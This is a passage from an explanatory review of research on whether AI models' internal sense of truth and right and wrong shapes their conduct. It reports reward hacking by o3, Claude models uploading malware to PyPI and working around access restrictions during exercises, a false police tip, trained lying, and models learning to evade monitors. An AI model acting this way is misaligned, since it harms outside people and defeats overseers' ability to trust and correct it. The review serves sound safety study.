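After this training, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Since the reward depended only on the model's own responses, the information behind the improvement must have come from the model, which learned to keep giving answers it could already produce.

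### Role-play and training on harmful advice

A model may assert what it would otherwise mark as false because it is deferring to a user or playing a character. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin might assert that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, as scientists of Darwin's time believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, investigated whether such role-play also changes a model's internal representation of truth.

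The study used 15 characters, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each character, it included false statements the character would have believed and false statements on the same topics the character would have rejected. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B were given the characters through prompts, examples, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and Open Character Training. The last method writes out a character's outlook, uses DPO to train the model towards it, then trains the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

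For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models on bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

They measured the internal change with truth probes, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also ran two tests of behaviour. In one, they had the model assert a false claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

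| Training | Change in probe score for false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned model identified itself as its character 98% of the time, so a failure to play the part does not explain why its probe scores changed so little. It defended true statements 64.9% of the time when the character would have accepted them, and defended the character's false beliefs far less often. It often withdrew a false belief while still speaking in character. This kind of role-play seems to change what the model says much more than what it represents as true.

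Training on bad medical advice had a deeper effect. The probe scores rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised people responsible for them, subjects unrelated to medicine. The truth direction also changed, and the cosine similarity between the directions before and after training was only 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each version, and the scores rose at least as much with the original probe. The truth direction survived Llama's ordinary tuning, but it may not survive every kind of further training.

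The sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable because they were measured on different statements. The figures for characters come from mistaken beliefs of the characters' time, the 0.28 increase comes from claims about atrocities, and the 56% rate covers a wider set of 13 categories. A model might defend an outdated scientific theory and deny an atrocity for different reasons, whatever its training. The amount of training does not explain the contrast, since character training with the same number of examples still produced smaller effects.

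The probes may also respond partly to plausibility. After fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, only 0.05 more than before, so they already scored well above the average false statement before the model learned to play any characters. An outdated theory that educated people once accepted is more plausible than an ordinary falsehood, and it also appears in many old books. The model defended claims with higher scores more often, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

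## What the accuracy does not show about uncheckable questions and about right and wrong

The tests described so far used questions whose answers someone could check, such as where a city is, what features a microwave has, or whether a short argument is valid. People also want to ask models questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a long program hides a subtle flaw, and to trust models to act well. A high true-or-false score is much weaker evidence that a model will answer those questions correctly or act well than it is that the model knows geography.

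### A truthful reporter and a judge-pleaser

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say whether pieces of code are correct, with every training example labelled correctly. A truthful model, which gives the answer it believes is true, would get a perfect score. So would an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer a competent engineer would accept. The two would behave identically except on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, where the truthful model would answer "incorrect" and the evaluation simulator would answer "correct".

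A longer test doesn't help to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before × P(answers if reporter) / P(answers if judge-pleaser)

Both models would give the same answers to every item the engineers can check, so the ratio is 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should still think so after 10,000 correct answers.

Mistakes in the labels can make matters worse, depending on whether the model can learn to predict them. Here are the scores of two invented models, both of which can always tell whether code is correct:

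| Labels | Truthful reporter | Judge-pleaser |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 100% |
| 5% wrong, at random | 95% | 95% |
| 5% wrong, always about the same kind of flaw | 95% | 100% |

In the last row, training would favour the judge-pleaser. Popular misconceptions can produce errors of this kind, because many raters share them.

A judge-pleaser need not be sycophantic in the usual sense. A competent judge would want the model to correct a user's mistake about the capital of Australia, so a judge-pleaser would correct it. Low scores on sycophancy tests therefore don't rule out a judge-pleaser either.

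### Answers that models learned to misreport

One way around the problem is to look for the answer in the model's activations instead of its output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of twelve sets of questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given Bob's name learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so "35 + 12 = 57" counted as true.

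The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard ones. "Easy" and "hard" meant the easiest and hardest quarters of each set, which for addition depended on the size of the smaller number. They measured success as

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe that learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe that learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than its training questions. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that used only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behaviour. It distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95.

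A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could have learned either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, since the two agreed. In the middle layers, it mostly learned the correct answer. This is encouraging because it means a model's activations can still carry the right answer when its output is wrong. But the same kind of probe recovered 88% of the gap on multiplication and only 40% on science questions.

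The experiment also does not rule out the judge-pleaser. To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues had to be able to check the hard questions too, so a direction for "what a competent person would accept" would have scored just as well as one for truth, as with Herrmann and Levinstein's example of wide belief. The fine-tuning was also light and tied the errors to a single name, so it may have left the original representations in place. Years of feedback from raters who share a misconception might change them.

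### What the impossibility result rules out

Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. They study eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a capable model to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about "latent" facts that the developers can't observe. In one of their examples, a model reads weather reports that contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The model may be able to infer the answer, but the developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't design a reward that depends directly on whether the sun was shining.

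An answer y to a question about some fact Y is honest, on their definition, if for every alternative y′

P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the model observes)

where P is the model's own probability. The answer is truthful if Y really is y. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a model that is capable enough and has enough information, under some technical conditions. This gives developers a reason to reward correct answers in the hope of getting honest ones.

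The difficulty arises when the model is used outside its training data. Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator who rewards whichever answer the evaluator thinks most likely. If this evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible is a judge-pleaser, as in the last row of the table above. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, being honest and matching the evaluator lead to the same answers throughout training. A training method that does not favor one kind of model over another when both perform equally well in training may therefore produce either an honest model or a judge-pleaser.

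Most of the theorem's other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it is in reality. Under these assumptions, the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of those variables, the model is never mistaken about what it observes, and the evaluator reasons from a correct picture of the world. Dropping them is therefore unlikely to help the developers.

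The proof relies mainly on indifference, the assumption that training does not favour one solution over another when both earn the same reward. The paper's abstract describes the result as a limit on all feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour, but a real training algorithm may have such a preference. Reporting the truth could be easier to learn than predicting both the truth and the judge's mistakes. The opposite is also possible, because pretraining text is full of human judgements for a model to imitate. The theorem gives no probability for either outcome. It shows that good feedback can't guarantee honesty, but good feedback may still often produce it.

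The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability for feedback during training, which would give developers a reason to prefer one of two models that behave alike. But a probe trained on statements that the same judges labelled could have the same problem.

Developers can also make more facts checkable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle confirmed it in 1846 by seeing the planet through a telescope. Better tools could make some questions about code or science checkable too, and each would give developers another chance to catch a judge-pleaser. Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever become observable.

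### From true and false to right and wrong

On moral questions, it is harder to say how a model that reports the truth would differ from one that says what its judges want to hear. A model can label "It is wrong to read a colleague's private letters without permission" true simply because most people would. Judging a case that its training text never discussed takes more than knowing what most people think, for example when the question is whether software that summarises employees' personal messages for their manager is wrong for the same reason.

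A true-or-false test of moral statements measures agreement with common verdicts and, if its cases are new, some skill in applying them, but not how the model behaves as an agent. Suppose the model is working as an agent and searches someone's mailbox for a password it needs. To recognise that this is wrong, it has to judge its own action without being asked, and even then it might carry on searching.

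When people disagree about a moral question, a model's score depends on whose answers the test uses. Suppose 60 of 100 raters think it wrong for a doctor to lie to comfort a dying patient, and 40 think it permissible. If the test uses the majority's verdict as its label, only a model that answers "wrong" is marked correct. A different hundred raters might reverse that label. Such a score measures how well the model predicts a group's opinion, which is useful to know but is not the same as moral knowledge.

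If there are moral truths independent of opinion, majorities can be wrong about them, as many past societies were about slavery, and a model that matched every label would repeat the majority's mistakes. If there are no such truths, a truthful model can report only what people think. The definition of honesty that Friedl and colleagues use requires a question to be about some fact, so it doesn't settle whether moral questions are. Test designers can avoid the difficulty by keeping only cases on which nearly everyone agrees. This makes the score easier to interpret but excludes the questions on which moral judgement would be most valuable.

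The evidence that preference training helps models recognise immoral actions is fairly old. In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues gave four small models 983 short descriptions of actions that people had labelled morally wrong, and asked whether each was against human morality. Before training, the models answered "no" to 56.8% of them on average. That share fell to 38.3% after reinforcement learning and 40.3% after DPO. But the same training made the models worse at recognising false answers, as measured by their accuracy on TruthfulQA.

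All 983 actions were wrong, so a program that always answered "yes" would have made no mistakes. In another part of the study, which asked whether the models agreed with stereotypes about groups of people, their rate of "yes" answers rose from below 40% to above 80%. A general lean towards "yes" could therefore explain part of the apparent moral progress, and adding an equal number of harmless actions would have shown how much. Li and colleagues also note that a model that gives ethical-sounding responses may still be unable to detect particular wrong acts.

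Newer models also have this problem, as some of their verdicts on Huang's moral dilemmas depended heavily on the answer words. Ying and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that models represent moral claims in an orderly way, because their probes trained on other ordinary statements also worked on statements about ethics. But those statements had conventional labels too, so the probes' success could reflect knowledge of what people think rather than moral knowledge.

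### What models answer about their own cheating

The most direct way to find out whether a model recognises its own misconduct is to ask it, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR had found that models sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring system instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead of working out the answer, its code looked up the one the scoring system had already computed, and it disabled part of the timing mechanism so that it appeared to run almost instantly.

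METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably but wrongly answered that its actions fit what the user wanted. But on many tasks, o3 cheated even though it could identify the cheating when asked.

In METR's tests, telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made little difference. It still planned to reward hack in a majority of runs. In another version, the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR notes that o3 could probably tell these situations were artificial, and that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which clever shortcuts are fair. Reward hacking was also rare overall on one large collection of tasks, at 0.7% of runs, but it was more than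 43 times as common on a set of research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function.

More capable models don't necessarily behave better. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an experiment with "impossible" versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more often. If more capable models are also better at labelling such behaviour as cheating, then better recognition went with worse conduct in this experiment.

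### Recognition in the middle of a task

METR asked its question after the model had produced its plan. A more recent investigation tracked how a model's answers changed while it was doing harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, it did have access.

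In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Shortly after settling on this plan, the model reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and "not okay". That moral judgment was correct, but the model went ahead because it wrongly concluded that the internet it could see was probably simulated.

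The model could have answered that question correctly. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the task, the model clearly treated only 1% of the pieces that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. A true-or-false test resembles the first condition because the model judges each statement separately and has no task that depends on the answer. High accuracy on such a test may be weak evidence of how the model will judge the same facts when one answer would force it to stop its task.

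Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the upload, the model answered that they might up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note (27% of the time) than when it did not (13%). When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took that back in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

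To test whether recognizing that the system was real changed what the model did, Anthropic edited the evidence just before the model committed to the upload, then let it continue. Signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model went ahead with the upload stayed at about 45%.

Recognition did matter when the evidence was unambiguous. When a line stated outright that the target was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns came in between.

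The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the internet was real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the same situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted this, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. So how closely a model's conduct follows what it recognises varies between models, and within a single model it varies with the kind of mistake.

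These experiments are limited because small changes in wording altered the models' answers, and Anthropic relied on other models to classify many of the results. In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have made such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

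Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) then reported milder cases. Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site indicating that the sender might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

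Anthropic described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and attributed most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Haiku would probably have marked "I have information about this murder" as false if asked. The task did not include that question, so being able to answer it correctly did not protect the police.

### Asking a model whether it lied

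A model's answers about its own conduct can change with its audience, so researchers have tried to infer the truth from its activations or from its answers to indirect questions. The hardest part is finding models that definitely represent the truth internally while stating something false. A model trained to claim the sky is green may now represent it as green, or may have learned only to repeat the claim automatically.

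For *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed what they were hiding. One had learned to assume that the user was female. When asked to translate a diary-like sentence into French, it reasoned that the user was a woman and used the feminine forms. But it reasoned that it should deny knowing the user's sex when asked directly whether it believed the user was male or female, and it did.

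The researchers compared several lie detectors. One probe read the model's activations during the suspect message, and another read them as the model answered the question "did you lie in the last message?" A third detector used only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives the median balanced accuracy on lies the researchers prompted and on lies they trained into the models.

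| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the message | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

On trained lies, two of the detectors were no better or barely better than guessing. The probe that uses a follow-up question still worked to some extent. It reached 85% when the researchers gave the model the secret about the user's gender through instructions instead of training, so the fine-tuning itself probably weakened the signal. The other two detectors did badly on this secret even when it came from instructions, which suggests that they had not learned a general sign of lying.

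A separate model that read the written reasoning classified the trained cases with 82% balanced accuracy. But the researchers had selected their models for reasoning that revealed the lie, which favoured this method. They acknowledge that the test is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some way to detect the lie. Models that hide their beliefs from every available method can't be included in such a test, so the results may be too favourable for the cases that matter most. All 13 models also came from two closely related versions of Qwen.

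Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they will be useful alongside other checks, even if they respond to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about beliefs, such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Given the results, the weak hope is still plausible, but the strong one is far from being met. All the detectors worked better on prompted lies as models became more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, which is a good sign for the future.

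### What recognition offers training and oversight

A model that can label an act as wrong is still much better than one that can't. Early game-playing programs exploited errors in their scoring but had no information about what their designers wanted, so nobody could have asked them whether they were cheating. If a model can answer that question, developers can have one copy check another's work and train the other copy to avoid what the checker flags, which METR describes as the obvious strategy. Developers can also remind an agent of its limits or have it review an action before taking it.

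Some evidence suggests that suitable training improves conduct. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the 30% figure is hard to apply to real situations. Additional training aimed at good behaviour also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic's alignment blog also reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models had resorted to blackmail.

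The reply is that recognition gives little assurance unless it changes what the model does. As a rough calculation, suppose a model avoids a wrong act only when it recognises the act and then acts on that recognition:

share of wrong acts avoided = share recognised × share of those it then refrains from

A model that recognises 95% of wrong acts and refrains from 20% of those it recognises avoids 19% of all wrong acts. Perfect recognition would raise that share only to 20%, while refraining from 60% of the acts it already recognises would raise it to 57%. True-or-false tests give evidence only about recognition, and only for acts that someone asks about. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use a representation before we call it a belief. A similar requirement makes sense for moral verdicts, because a verdict that never affects conduct is of little use to the people who rely on the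 model.

Using a second model as a monitor helps only if its judgement is independent. Anthropic found that monitors that blocked actions as they happened would have caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the internet was simulated. These monitors could presumably recognise an attack on real systems as wrong, but they relied on the attacking model's account of the facts.

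Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide its cheating. If developers penalise a model whenever the monitor catches it cheating, the model can earn the same reward by not cheating or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. The reward does not separate these two behaviours, just as it does not separate a truthful reporter from a judge-pleaser. METR warns that such training could remove the obvious cheating and leave the subtle kind, and cites experiments in which models learned to evade their monitors. It suggests that when a monitor finds an exploit, developers should fix the scoring system instead of punishing the model, so that the model has less to gain from hiding what it does.
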